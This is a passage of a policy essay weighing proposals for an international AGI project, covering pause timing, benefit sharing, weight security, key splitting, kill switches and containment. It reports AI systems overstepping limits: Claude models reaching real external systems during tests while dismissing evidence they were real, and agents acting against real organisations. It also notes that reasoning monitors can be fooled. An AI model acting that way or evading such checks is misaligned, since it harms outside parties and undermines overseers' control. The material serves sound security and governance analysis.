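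The case for a coalition depends heavily on the alternative. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes how the American government might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to take over AGI development and in effect stop frontier training elsewhere. A coalition whose founders could block major decisions looks clearly better than that, but its advantage over several well-regulated companies looks much more doubtful. MacAskill has become more hesitant about the plan since first writing it. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion would be fairly mild and that ordinary commercial incentives would be enough to make AI safe.

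### Earlier AGI in exchange for control

MAGIC would slow AI development, while MacAskill's project would at first speed it up by paying for training runs perhaps 3 or 10 times larger than would otherwise happen. He wants the project to be far enough ahead that it could stop at dangerous moments without losing its lead, and says he would "gladly trade earlier-AGI" for that control.

Epoch AI reports that training compute grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, a training run 3 times larger than others would be about eight months ahead, and one 10 times larger about 17 months ahead. Suppose that in January 2032 outsiders would build an AI able to do AI research. If compute were all that mattered, a project with 10 times as much might build one in August 2030. It could then pause for 17 months without being overtaken.

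The pause would move 17 months from before AIs can do research to after, without adding time overall. MacAskill thinks the later months are worth more because thousands of AI researchers could then work on safety. Even if these AIs were not perfectly aligned, he expects that people could control or pay them, provided they were only about as capable as humans. The escapes from containment that Bengio describes make that less reassuring. Everyone outside the project would also have 17 fewer months to prepare.

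The lead might not last, either. Hadshar and Davidson warn that China could respond by centralising its own development and speeding up. They add that leaders who had justified the project as a way to beat China would find it harder to stop at the crucial time. The extra chips would also remain after the pause. They could run many more AI researchers at once, so if the project restarted too early, they would make the intelligence explosion faster.

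Cost is another obstacle. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and doubts that governments would easily spend $10 trillion on a run ten times larger. He would therefore like the project to start fairly soon, while a large lead is still affordable.

The trade is worth making only if the project would use its lead to pause. Under MacAskill's rules, the members could write a pause into the safety policy by a two-thirds vote. Without that provision, starting the next training run would be an ordinary decision, which the United States could make alone.

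## How would the benefits be shared?

Most countries would have little or no say over a joint project, so they would judge it mainly by what it gave them. MAGIC would give its members scientific discoveries first and a share of wider economic gains later. "Intelsat for AGI" would offer AI access, trade and part of the profits to every country that kept to the plan's limits. The largest benefits under either plan would arrive only after the project had become very powerful, when it would have the least to lose by breaking its promises.

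### What a country could receive

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) divides the possible benefits into resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and money. For a consortium, it also matters how much each benefit costs to extend to one more country and whether the consortium could take it back.

| Benefit | Cost of adding one more country | Can the project withdraw it? |
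|---|---|---|
| Research results | Almost nothing | No |
| Access to a model over the internet | Computing for each use | Yes, at once |
| A model the country runs itself | Almost nothing to copy, but the country needs chips | Not reliably |
| Computing time | Whatever the country uses, which others then cannot | Yes if remote; donated chips are hard to recover |
| Profits | Smaller shares for everyone else | Future payments only |
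| A say in decisions | Less influence for others, and slower decisions | Only as the treaty allows |

Research results are the easiest benefit to share. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) contrasts two inventions. The Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in seventeenth-century London, developed forceps for difficult births and hid them from other doctors for more than three generations. Volvo let every carmaker use its 1959 seat belt for free. Volvo gave up royalties but almost nothing else by sharing the design, and it could not have taken that knowledge back once its competitors had it.

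When people use the model over the internet, its operator pays for the computing each time and can cut off a country immediately. The price can exclude poor users. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month, and Dennis and colleagues calculate that a year's subscription would take at least 20% of the average income in low-income countries. They note that the cost of each use is falling rapidly.

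Belfield considers a more generous option, in which the project would transfer its model to a licensed body in each participating country. That body could adapt the model and offer it to local users. The country would depend less on the project, but the project could never be sure of recovering every copy. (Online access carries a smaller version of this risk, because users can train an imitation on a model's answers.)

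Countries could also receive computing time to develop their own AI. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends public computing centres with an explicit duty to serve developing countries, with development banks and donors helping to pay for access. Under a compute cap, someone would have to check that no recipient used the time for forbidden training.

A consortium that wants to enforce a ban will prefer to share benefits it can later withdraw, which gives sensible recipients a reason to prefer more permanent ones. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country could come to rely on foreign AI for its public services and then face threats to cut off its access. Iran drew a similar lesson about relying on foreign suppliers from Eurodif, the France-based uranium enrichment consortium in which it had invested.

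*Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on American strategy, distinguishes benefit-sharing from "power-sharing", which changes how strong the recipient is relative to the giver. It suggests ways to share AI without giving up a lead, such as offering models one to three generations old or limiting how fast they run. But it argues that benefits alone would probably not persuade China to stop developing extremely advanced AI, because the United States could break its word and leave China with little in return.

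### Discoveries first, or a share of everything

Hausenloy and colleagues hope that MAGIC's narrow scientific systems might cure cancer or extend life. If MAGIC published a cure, non-members could copy it as cheaply as members could, so the cure would give countries outside the ban little reason to join. MAGIC could restrict the cure through patents or secrecy, but it would then be withholding a lifesaving treatment, much as the Chamberlen family did when it kept the obstetric forceps secret for generations. The paper cites TRIPS, the world trade agreement on intellectual property, as a precedent for giving poorer countries access to medicines. TRIPS is an awkward precedent because it also required most of its members to grant patents on medicines, and much of the access came through exceptions.

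MAGIC's larger gains would come from general-purpose systems that automated much of the work people do now. Member states would deploy these systems, so the profits would probably appear first in countries that already had the businesses to use them. Hausenloy and colleagues want a mechanism to distribute the gains equitably but offer no formula, and dividing the gains equally among countries would give very different results from dividing them equally among people.

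The plan Forethought published is much more specific. Countries in good standing could buy access to the project's publicly available models, trade in AI-made products and receive part of the profits. They would also get a promise that nobody would use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty, and "a fair share of newly-valuable resources", which the plan does not define. Members would get all this, plus profits in proportion to their investment and the right to buy advanced chips. Countries that broke the limits would lose all AI-related trade.

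These benefits are easier to withhold than a published cure, which gives countries a stronger reason to comply but also makes recipients more vulnerable to being cut off. The plan's summary describes access as "cheap", but the draft treaty only lets countries buy it and sets no price. Under the draft, a country's good standing also depends on a two-thirds vote, which the United States might be able to win alone.

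### Ten percent of the profits

Intelsat for AGI would split the 10% of equity reserved for countries in good standing, half equally among them and half by population. If the project made a $1 trillion profit in a year and 190 countries with a combined 8.3 billion people qualified, each half would be worth $50 billion. Each country would receive about $263 million from the equal half, plus about $6 per inhabitant from the population half.

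India has roughly 1.47 billion people and Iceland roughly 400,000.

| | India | Iceland |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share | $263 million | $263 million |
| Population share | $8.9 billion | $2.4 million |
| Total | $9.1 billion | $266 million |
| Per head | $6.20 | $664 |

Although India would receive 34 times as much as Iceland in total, Iceland would receive more than 100 times as much per person. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would get around $26,000 per person. If the project divided the whole 10% by population, everyone would get about $12 and Iceland's total would fall to about $5 million.

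The equal half makes some sense as a reward for keeping to the limits, because a small country could host a forbidden data centre too. It makes much less sense as a way to help people. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, based partly on human rights and partly on the "global tree of knowledge", the shared body of learning that inventors draw on. Neither argument gives an Icelander a larger claim than an Indian. The human rights argument favours the poor, since they concede that it weakens once people's basic needs are met.

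About one person in ten worldwide lives on less than $3 a day. India's $6.20 per head is roughly two days' income at that level. If the whole 10% went to the people below that line, each would get about $120. These sums would grow with the project's profits, but so would the payments to everyone else. The United States would receive $520 billion for its 52%, or about $1,500 per American, although it would have paid for its equity, while the reserved shares appear to be free.

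For India, $9.1 billion is only about 0.2% of annual output, so a government considering its own frontier programme would probably care much more about access and trade.

The 10% is also only what the founders choose to offer. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) points out that AI's value may depend on workers, data, energy and public research in many countries, so the country hosting a leading company is not the only one with a legitimate claim on its profits. Royalties or a tax collected where the income arises could recognise those contributions, and the founders might find such claims harder to reduce than a voluntary share.

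### Whether access would help

Money can be more useful to a country than access to an AI model, because the country can spend it on whatever it lacks most. A model is of little use to a school without electricity. Ho and colleagues, who proposed a Frontier AI Collaborative, warned that the obstacles for underserved people "run much deeper than access alone", so the Collaborative would also have to support education, infrastructure and local businesses. That would be expensive, and they were unsure whether it would do more good than other development programmes. For safety, the Collaborative might also have to exclude states likely to use its technology for non-peaceful purposes.

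Later research strengthens these doubts. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh report that two billion people have no internet access. Dennis and colleagues report that 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023, and cite a study there in which 47% of urban residents had access but only 12% of rural residents did. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (2026) argues that AGI would not abolish such inequalities, because existing institutions would shape its effects. AI systems that allocate resources already favour people and businesses in formal, data-rich settings. A farmer who trades in cash and has no bank records might get little from an AI that decides who receives credit.

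Mobile phones are the best counterexample. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite evidence that phones improved livelihoods, education and public health in low-income countries, without the long delays that institutional reform often involves. AI might spread the same way, and people in more than 150 countries have already downloaded open models. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) distinguish this spread through markets from deliberate sharing, and think rivalry between the United States and China strongly affects who benefits. A ban would make deliberate sharing more important, because it would remove the competition that now gives developers a reason to cut prices and release open models.

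Dennis and colleagues would start with internet infrastructure and narrow AI tools for areas such as health and farming. These are sensible choices because they are useful and carry little risk. They also don't require a consortium, so governments could begin before agreeing on who should build AGI.

### Why countries might not believe the promise

A pledge to share enormous profits becomes much more expensive once the profits exist. Rich countries have often failed to keep easier promises. The United Nations has long asked them to spend 0.7% of national income on foreign aid, but only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded that target in 2023. Companies can also weaken their promises. OpenAI initially capped investors' returns, with profits above the cap going to its non-profit parent, but Dennis and colleagues report that by early 2025 it was planning to drop the cap to attract investors.

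*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains why powerful AI would make such promises harder to believe. It discusses an American promise not to use AI to threaten other countries' survival, but the same reasoning applies to promises to share benefits. AI could make a country so much richer and stronger that a penalty that seems severe today would seem trivial (a "power shift"). A government's aims could also change (a "type shift"), either because new people take office or because power changes the people already there.

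A power shift could defeat a financial guarantee. Suppose the project's leading country places $100 billion in escrow with a neutral party, which would pay it to the other countries if the leader stopped sharing profits. At $1 trillion of annual profit, the deposit would cover the reserved 10% for a year. If profits rose to $10 trillion, it would cover only about five weeks, and after that the leader would gain by breaking the agreement. The leader would have to keep adding to the deposit as profits grew.

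*Sharing the AI Windfall* considers other safeguards, including outside inspectors, a treaty ratified by Congress, and an exchange of small, reversible steps. It acknowledges that all of these might fail if the leading country could break its commitments with almost no consequences. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open question what recourse others would have against a party with sole control of AI development.

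Paying early would help, because nobody can take back a discovery or a completed payment. But if the project paid for everything in advance, it could no longer reward later compliance. It would be better to pay after each period in which inspectors confirmed that a country had kept to the limits, so that neither side would have to trust the other for very long.

Physical control would provide stronger protection than a schedule. Under Intelsat for AGI, the other founding countries would host half the computing power, so they could seize it or switch it off if Washington broke the agreement. Countries outside the founding group would have no such protection, so the promise would be least credible to the poor countries with the least power to enforce it.

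Patell and Guest offer some reason for optimism. Weaker assurances might be enough if other governments doubt that AI will give anyone overwhelming power, or expect the leader's advantage to be temporary. A country that could never have built frontier AI might also accept the limits even if it expected only part of what the project promised.

### Shares instead of a joint builder

The 2025 "open global investment" model would spread ownership without creating a joint international project to build AI. One or more companies would develop AGI under government regulation, and people, pension funds and governments around the world would buy their shares. The host government would promise not to nationalise the companies or impose confiscatory taxes. This model would need much less new diplomacy than MAGIC because it roughly resembles today's AI industry.

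The argument that open investment is fair compares it with an American national project. A Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. If Americans, who are 4.2% of the world's people, owned a national project in equal shares, the worldwide coefficient for its ownership would be about 0.96. The coefficient for worldwide share ownership is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. Open investment is therefore more equal by this measure, but a national project is a low standard, and people without savings would own nothing directly in either case.

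Buying a share is also different from being given one. If India bought $9 billion of shares at the market price, it would pay about what investors thought the future profits were worth, so it would come out ahead only if AI turned out to be more profitable than they expected. The reserved equity in Intelsat for AGI would be a real transfer, even if a small one.

Taxes could redistribute some of the gains. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* suggests an extra 10% marginal tax on incomes or capital gains above $1 trillion. Rates close to 100% would be confiscation, which the model rules out. But governments would collect these taxes for their own budgets, so people in countries with few shareholders would still depend on foreign aid.

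The model's main advantage is credibility, because a government that seized an AGI company would be taking property not only from foreigners but also from its own wealthy and influential citizens, who would probably resist. This protection relies on existing property law and owners' self-interest, which may last longer than a new treaty. But it would not stop the host government from restricting exports of the best AI, so foreign shareholders might receive dividends while their countries went without the technology.

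Owning shares would not oblige a country to limit its own AI development. Under the proposal, companies could reserve shares with extra votes for citizens of countries that accept common rules, which would create a modest incentive to accept them. According to the proposal, foreign shareholdings alone would probably not make America's rivals give up their own projects.

An international fund could give people without savings a stake in AI companies. Dennis and colleagues describe one that would buy shares and distribute the dividends across countries. Its income would tend to rise as the companies succeeded, and so perhaps as AI disrupted more jobs. But if AI companies made $1 trillion a year in profit and investors valued them at 20 times that, a 10% stake would cost $2 trillion. The founders of a joint project could instead set aside a 10% stake from the start and pay for it through lower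 returns.

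## What security would the project need?

A ban on training does little if someone can steal a finished model. GPT-4 cost a reported $78 million to train, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* by RAND (2024), an American research organisation. Running such a model costs less than half a cent for about every 750 words. A thief could therefore obtain and run a forbidden system without exceeding a compute cap.

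A consortium would face four security threats. Outsiders might steal the model's weights. Its own staff, contractors or member governments might leak them. The host country might seize the site. The AI itself might escape, or attack other systems from inside the site. A defence against one threat may do nothing about the others. For example, encryption that keeps a foreign spy from reading the weights does not stop a leak by an employee who is allowed to see the decrypted model, and loyal employees could not stop the host country's army from seizing the site.

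### The case for one site, and the cost

Governments could spend their whole security budget on a single site, with one building, one network and one group of people to protect. Forethought lists easier protection of model weights as a benefit of a monopoly. Strict security also slows research, so a company that adopts it risks falling behind less careful rivals. A consortium protected by a ban on rival projects would not face that risk. It would also not have to keep its best model online for customers, a requirement that RAND treats as a major limit on how far companies can isolate their models.

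But attackers would concentrate their efforts too. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of five laboratories has a 4% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is then about 18%. If four of the laboratories close and nothing else changes, it falls to 4%. But if the spies who had divided their time among all five focus on the remaining one and raise its risk to 20%, closing the others will not have reduced the chance of a theft.

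The consortium's model would also be more valuable to steal. A model stolen from a company competes with several others of similar ability, but under a working ban, a model stolen from the consortium would have no equal outside it. Concentrating development at one site is safer only if security improves by more than the incentive to steal grows, so the consortium would need far better security than any company has today.

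### MAGIC's defences

Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC to keep its sensitive systems off the internet and use specialised encrypted hardware. Guards, cameras and biometric checks would control entry. Each scientist would see only part of the research and would undergo strict background checks and continuing "lifestyle monitoring". Scientists would also sign non-disclosure agreements enforceable by imprisonment, and non-compete clauses to stop them doing similar work after they left.

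Isolation is a strong defence against remote theft, partly because the weights of frontier models take up terabytes. If a site let out no more than 10 gigabytes a day, copying a five-terabyte model out over the network would take 500 days, and guards would have a good chance of noticing. This limit would not stop someone from carrying the model out on a disk.

RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, ranging from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. Some can reach isolated networks. Attackers have already used the vast majority of the 38 methods. The 32 experts RAND interviewed disagreed about many of the more exotic ones, but they generally agreed that insiders are a significant danger.

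### The Manhattan Project was not secret from Moscow

Hausenloy and colleagues argue that "with sufficient motivation and resources, secret information can stay secret". They cite the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. They say the US military hid the project's nature from 1942 to 1946, although about 130,000 people worked on it at its peak.

The Manhattan Project hid its purpose from the public and most of its own workers until President Truman announced the Hiroshima bombing in August 1945, but Soviet intelligence had sources inside it. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, another physicist there, began passing secrets at 19, and the machinist David Greenglass supplied sketches. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed the American design. Fuchs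 did not confess until 1950, and the United States never prosecuted Hall.

The Manhattan Project is a very discouraging precedent for MAGIC, because its secrecy failed against the state with the strongest motive to break it, even though nearly everyone involved was loyal. In a project of 130,000 people, 13 would still leak the secret if 99.99% kept it.

Fuchs came to America with a British team, and the Americans relied on British assurances that he was trustworthy. A consortium would similarly depend on every member's vetting. The problem arose again after the war, when Urenco's centrifuge designs were stolen through a Dutch subcontractor.

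Restricting scientists to their own part of the work might have limited the damage. But Robert Oppenheimer encouraged them to discuss one another's work at Los Alamos, because they solved problems faster that way. Safety researchers also need to share their work, because someone who sees only a fragment of a system will struggle to judge whether the whole is dangerous.

MAGIC has an advantage over the Manhattan Project because far fewer people would need access to its weights. Its ideas would be harder to protect than its weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away a technique that improves AI. In 2023 a hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole private information about its technology. A ban would help, since a rival with a stolen idea would still need chips to use it.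 But if the idea made training more efficient, the rival could build a stronger system without exceeding the cap.

The threat of prison could also deter a scientist who believed that MAGIC's next system was unsafe from warning anyone outside. The treaty would have to name an independent body, with its own security clearance, to which staff could lawfully report such concerns.

### How well developers protect their models now

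RAND defines five security levels by the attackers that each should withstand.

| Security level | Attackers a site should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

A consortium that alone held the world's most powerful AI would be a top-priority target, so it would need SL5. According to RAND, a former FBI director implied that China has more than 175,000 hackers. RAND's experts also said that the public never learns of most attacks by well-resourced states.

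Leading developers do not publish a verified security level. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, estimates that they are at about SL3. Google DeepMind had earlier said that it had implemented SL2, according to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. Even SL3 is two levels below what a consortium would need, and that estimate may be too high. In April 2026, an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day its limited release began.

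Nobody can simply buy Security Level 5 (SL5) protection. The first revision of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared only in May 2026, and it aims for a site that could "plausibly thwart" the best-equipped attackers, which falls short of a guarantee. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to help the United States reach SL5. A consortium that opened before such an effort succeeded would collect the most valuable models in one place without knowing how to protect them.

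Security also affects safety. If rivals can immediately steal an AI that speeds up AI research, the developer risks being overtaken when it slows down for safety. MAGIC's plan to stop whenever it lacks proof of safety therefore depends on its security as well as on the ban.

### Seizure by the host

RAND's analysis of state attackers mostly concerns secret theft by foreign countries. But RAND warns that an organisation would find it much harder to protect itself in a country whose intelligence services use state power against domestic targets, and it includes military takeover among its 38 attack methods. A host country could quickly seize even a site that was very well protected against foreign spies.

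MAGIC proposes hosting the project in a neutral country such as Singapore. If a small host country seized the site, other members could punish it more easily than a large one, but a large country could also more easily threaten or invade it. Singapore is short of land and power, and it paused approvals of new data centres for about three years from 2019.

MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" would put half of the computing power in the United States, so it needs other protections. The weights would be encrypted, with parts distributed among the nine founders, and nobody could decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders agreed. MacAskill proposes this only "if technically feasible".

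The founders can keep the encrypted weights whole and divide the key, a short secret number that unlocks them, using a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. In the simplest case, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder gets one other point on the line. Any two holders can draw the line and read off the key, but a single holder cannot, because lines through one point can cross the axis at any height.

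For a threshold of six, the line becomes a curve that takes six points to determine. The method uses arithmetic in which numbers wrap around, so five founders who combined their shares would still find every possible key equally likely, however powerful their computers. Any six of the nine founders could unlock the weights, which allows 84 different groups. Any four could block use of the model by refusing, because only five shares would remain.

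Splitting the key would also make theft much harder. Suppose each founder has a 10% chance of losing its share to spies, independently of the others. A thief would get the six shares needed in only about one case in 16,000. If every founder instead held a complete key, the chance that at least one would lose it is 61%. (The risks would not really be independent, because one spy agency might find a flaw in equipment that all nine used.)

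Washington might not accept this rule, because 28 of the 84 groups that could unlock the weights do not include the United States. The founders' voting rule lets nothing pass without American votes, but six other founders could unlock the weights against American wishes. The founders could prevent this by first splitting the key into two halves, both needed to unlock the weights. The United States would hold one half, and the other eight founders would share the second so that any five of them could reconstruct it. That would leave 56 possible groups, all including the United States, which could then single-handedly block any use of the model.

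### What happens once the model is running

Splitting the key protects a stored model well, but it gives almost no protection while the model is running, because a computer must decrypt the weights to run it. Once the founders unlocked a model for use in an American data centre, the American government could try to copy it there.

Protected hardware is meant to close this gap. The weights stay encrypted until they are inside a sealed part of the processor, and the processor can issue a signed statement of which software it is running. Founders could check this statement before releasing their shares. Companies already sell chips with these features to cloud customers. But researchers with physical access to such machines have repeatedly extracted secrets from them, and a host government would have all the access it wanted. RAND's list also includes breaking physical hardware security. Protected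 hardware is useful against ordinary thieves, but eight countries should not yet rely on it to restrain the one hosting the project.

The founders would also have kill switches. A host could easily block an order to shut down a data centre by cutting the cable. A better switch would use chips that stop unless they keep receiving fresh permission from abroad, so that cutting the cable would stop them too. The host might still tamper with the chips, and no switch can erase a copy of the model that has already left the data centre.

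If any one founder could use the switch, it would also be much easier to abuse than the key. A thief would need to compromise six founders to get the model, while a saboteur could halt it by compromising just one. With the same invented 10% risk for each founder, there is a 61% chance that at least one could be compromised. That risk may be acceptable, since an unnecessary shutdown does less harm than a theft.

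Key splitting is the only mature protection of the three. Shared kill switches for a frontier data centre have only been proposed, so the founders would have to build and test them before the model became valuable enough to seize.

### Many members, few insiders

The ban works best if every country joins, but the project's secrets become harder to protect as more people learn them. MAGIC's compromise, a moratorium open to every state and a small research staff, is reasonable, but it asks most governments to give up frontier AI in favour of a laboratory whose work they cannot see. They would at least need inspectors they trusted and the laboratory was willing to admit.

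Sharing the benefits creates another security risk, because a model that answers questions over the internet from 190 countries is not isolated. The consortium could keep its newest system offline and serve older ones from separate machines. Even then, users could copy some of an older model's ability without access to its weights by training another model on its answers, a technique called distillation.

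In a joint advisory of September 2026, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI, of distilling American models since at least late 2024. They say the companies extracted billions of tokens (pieces of words) over millions of requests and hid where the requests came from. The agencies call the practice the core of the companies' AI strategy, though they accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique. This is one government's accusation against its main rival's companies, and the companies' progress may have other causes.

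The gap between the two countries' models has been narrow in at least one field, hacking. Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that DeepSeek and Z.AI models with openly available weights matched the hacking ability of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier.

A compute cap would give a consortium some protection that American companies lack, because it would also limit distillation, which is training one model on another's answers. A country could lawfully train only a small imitation of the consortium's model. That imitation might still be much better than anything else the country could build under the cap, since a stronger model's answers make very good training data.

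The agencies recommend watching for suspicious patterns of use, sharing intelligence between companies, and subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers. Altering answers would be awkward for an international body, because a government that had given up its own frontier programme in exchange for access might discover that the consortium had secretly given it worse answers. The treaty should probably require the consortium to limit or suspend access openly instead, even though that would warn a copier to change tactics.

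### Containing the consortium's own AI

The consortium would have to study AI systems before it knew whether they were safe, so its site would need to contain them as well as keep thieves out. Two pieces of evidence from 2026 suggest that this will be hard.

In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic concluded that the models tended to dismiss evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide what they had done and no goals beyond the assigned tasks.

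Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the isolation had worked as intended. That supports MAGIC's plan to disconnect its systems, but it also shows that planning isolation doesn't guarantee it. The consortium would need outsiders to test the isolation repeatedly, and preferably a physical separation that no software setting could override.

Anthropic had trouble finding the incidents. Its first search, of about 141,000 test records, missed one of the four, though a wider search of 481 million records found no others as serious. Its testing before release had also not predicted behaviour this severe. A consortium could easily fail in the same ways. Anthropic has given METR, an independent evaluation group, wide access to investigate, and a consortium could make that kind of access permanent.

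When Anthropic tested its newer safeguards against the incidents, those that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor that reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the worst case, because it accepted the model's mistaken claim that everything was simulated. The site's monitors should therefore judge an AI by its actions, without relying on its explanation.

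In a simulated version of that case, newer Claude models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for the model involved in the worst incident. A 30% failure rate is still far too high for a laboratory to depend on the AI's good behaviour.

The other evidence is about what an AI could do if it tried. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted weakness. The two OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run, without human help. An older OpenAI model never succeeded. Until April, no model had completed even the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network.

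According to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), the institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the harder network. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 of computing.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The result therefore does not show that an outsider could use the public version to break into a well-guarded company. The head start gives a consortium less reason to discount the result, because an AI under study would already be inside the site. Live defenders would help, but they would have to be fast and always on duty.

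RAND's levels rank attackers by their resources, but an AI model could let a criminal group attempt attacks that once took a state. A site that can stop criminals today might not stop them in two years. Nevo warns that AI will increasingly help attackers with fewer resources, so the consortium would have to keep testing its defences against the newest models.

Defenders can use the same tools. AISI used frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in its own research platform, the kind of error behind Anthropic's incidents. AISI still had its own incident in 2026, when AI agents in a routine test took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). AISI has since changed how it secures its tests and says it has more work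 to do.

In October 2026, American agencies led by CISA and the NSA issued guidance on containing models during tests. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) calls it the federal government's most detailed guidance on the subject. It is voluntary, but a treaty could make similar rules binding on the consortium from its first day.

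Formal guarantees about the AI's behaviour would eventually make the site's defences less critical, but they could not replace those defences at the start. The consortium would have to build and examine a system before anyone could confirm that a guarantee applied to it. Until then, it would be safest to keep the system physically disconnected, give it only the computing power each test required, and stop if the people guarding it could no longer tell what it was doing.

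## Could such a project be set up, and who would have to agree?

Besides a secure site, the project would need chips and staff, and governments would have to pay for both. The cost depends heavily on whether a ban is in force. Without one, a coalition racing against private companies would need a great deal of money, though only its own members would have to agree. A consortium protected by a ban could spend much less, but the United States and China would have to agree to the ban first. States have taken a few small steps towards building AI jointly and almost none towards banning others from building it.

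### The cost of catching up without a ban

Twenty-nine researchers argued in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's November 2025 blueprint that bridge powers could produce frontier models by pooling their resources. They would start far behind the United States and China. In October 2025 the United States had about 1,079,000 H100-equivalents (chips counted by how many Nvidia H100s would do the same work), China had 231,000, and the other six G7 countries together had 79,000. These counts come from Epoch AI's database of known clusters, so they are better for comparing countries than for measuring totals. They also went out of date quickly. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was doubling about every nine months.

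Even 79,000 chips would have been enough to train a model at the 2025 frontier. MIRI's researchers estimate that 16 H100s need two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. At that rate, 79,000 chips could repeat the training of Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, in about 11 weeks if all of them were used for a single run.

Leading training runs keep getting larger, so a coalition would need more and more computing power to match them. The table below shows the blueprint's cost projections and the time a coalition would need for one leading run if such runs kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4. The last column adds the European Union's five planned "Gigafactories", data centres due to hold at least 100,000 chips each by 2027, and counts each chip as one H100.

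| Year | Cost of a leading training run | Cost of the cluster | Time with 79,000 chips | Time with 579,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion | $3 billion | 11 weeks | 10 days |
| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion | 1 year | 7 weeks |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion | 5 years | 8 months |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion | 25 years | 3½ years |

On these assumptions, the Gigafactories would make the coalition competitive again in 2027, but it would fall behind a year later unless it kept buying chips. The last column is somewhat pessimistic because newer chips are faster than H100s. But it also rests on the very optimistic assumption that every chip in several countries works on a single model.

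The projected costs are probably too low. They cover hardware and electricity for one training run but leave out salaries and failed experiments. The blueprint cites Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and expected runs to cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026, more than four times the blueprint's own figure. It also cites Epoch AI's warning that the method behind such estimates is unreliable. If the blueprint's growth rate held until 2030, a leading run would cost about $38 billion, far below MacAskill's $1 trillion.

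The EU commitments that the blueprint counts total a little over €20 billion, far less than the largest technology companies plan to spend. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The four plans add up to as much as $740 billion.

A coalition would not need to match that sum, however, because much of the companies' money pays for running models for customers, a cost that grows with the number of users. Training a model costs the same however many people use it, so ten countries can split the bill. The blueprint also proposes saving money by betting on new methods, and cites DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, which got fairly close to the frontier while spending less. Those examples make it reasonable to hope that a coalition could stay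 a little behind the frontier, but they are weaker support for a promise to lead.

Staff might be easier to find than chips. Of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count would include a Canadian who has spent twenty years in California. The blueprint suggests that a public mission and good salaries could bring such people home.

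The proposal's most serious weakness, acknowledged in its endnotes, is that the project would in practice need American chips to get enough computing power. The US government could therefore stop it by blocking their sale. Even a consortium that placed no limits on anyone else's AI development would need the United States to tolerate it, though the United States would not have to sign the agreement.

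The blueprint answers doubters by arguing that even a partnership that never reached the frontier would leave its members with better data, more computing power and some returned researchers. It concedes that only frontier models would end their dependence on foreign AI.

### How a ban would shrink the task

A working ban would stop the frontier from moving, so the consortium would have to fund only one row of the table. If the ban took effect at the 2026 level, one training run costing about $1.1 billion would match any run outside the consortium. CERN's members contribute more than that each year. Without a ban, the consortium would need a run of that size in 2026, another at $2.8 billion in 2027 and a third at $6.6 billion in 2028, and would then have to fund another in 2029.

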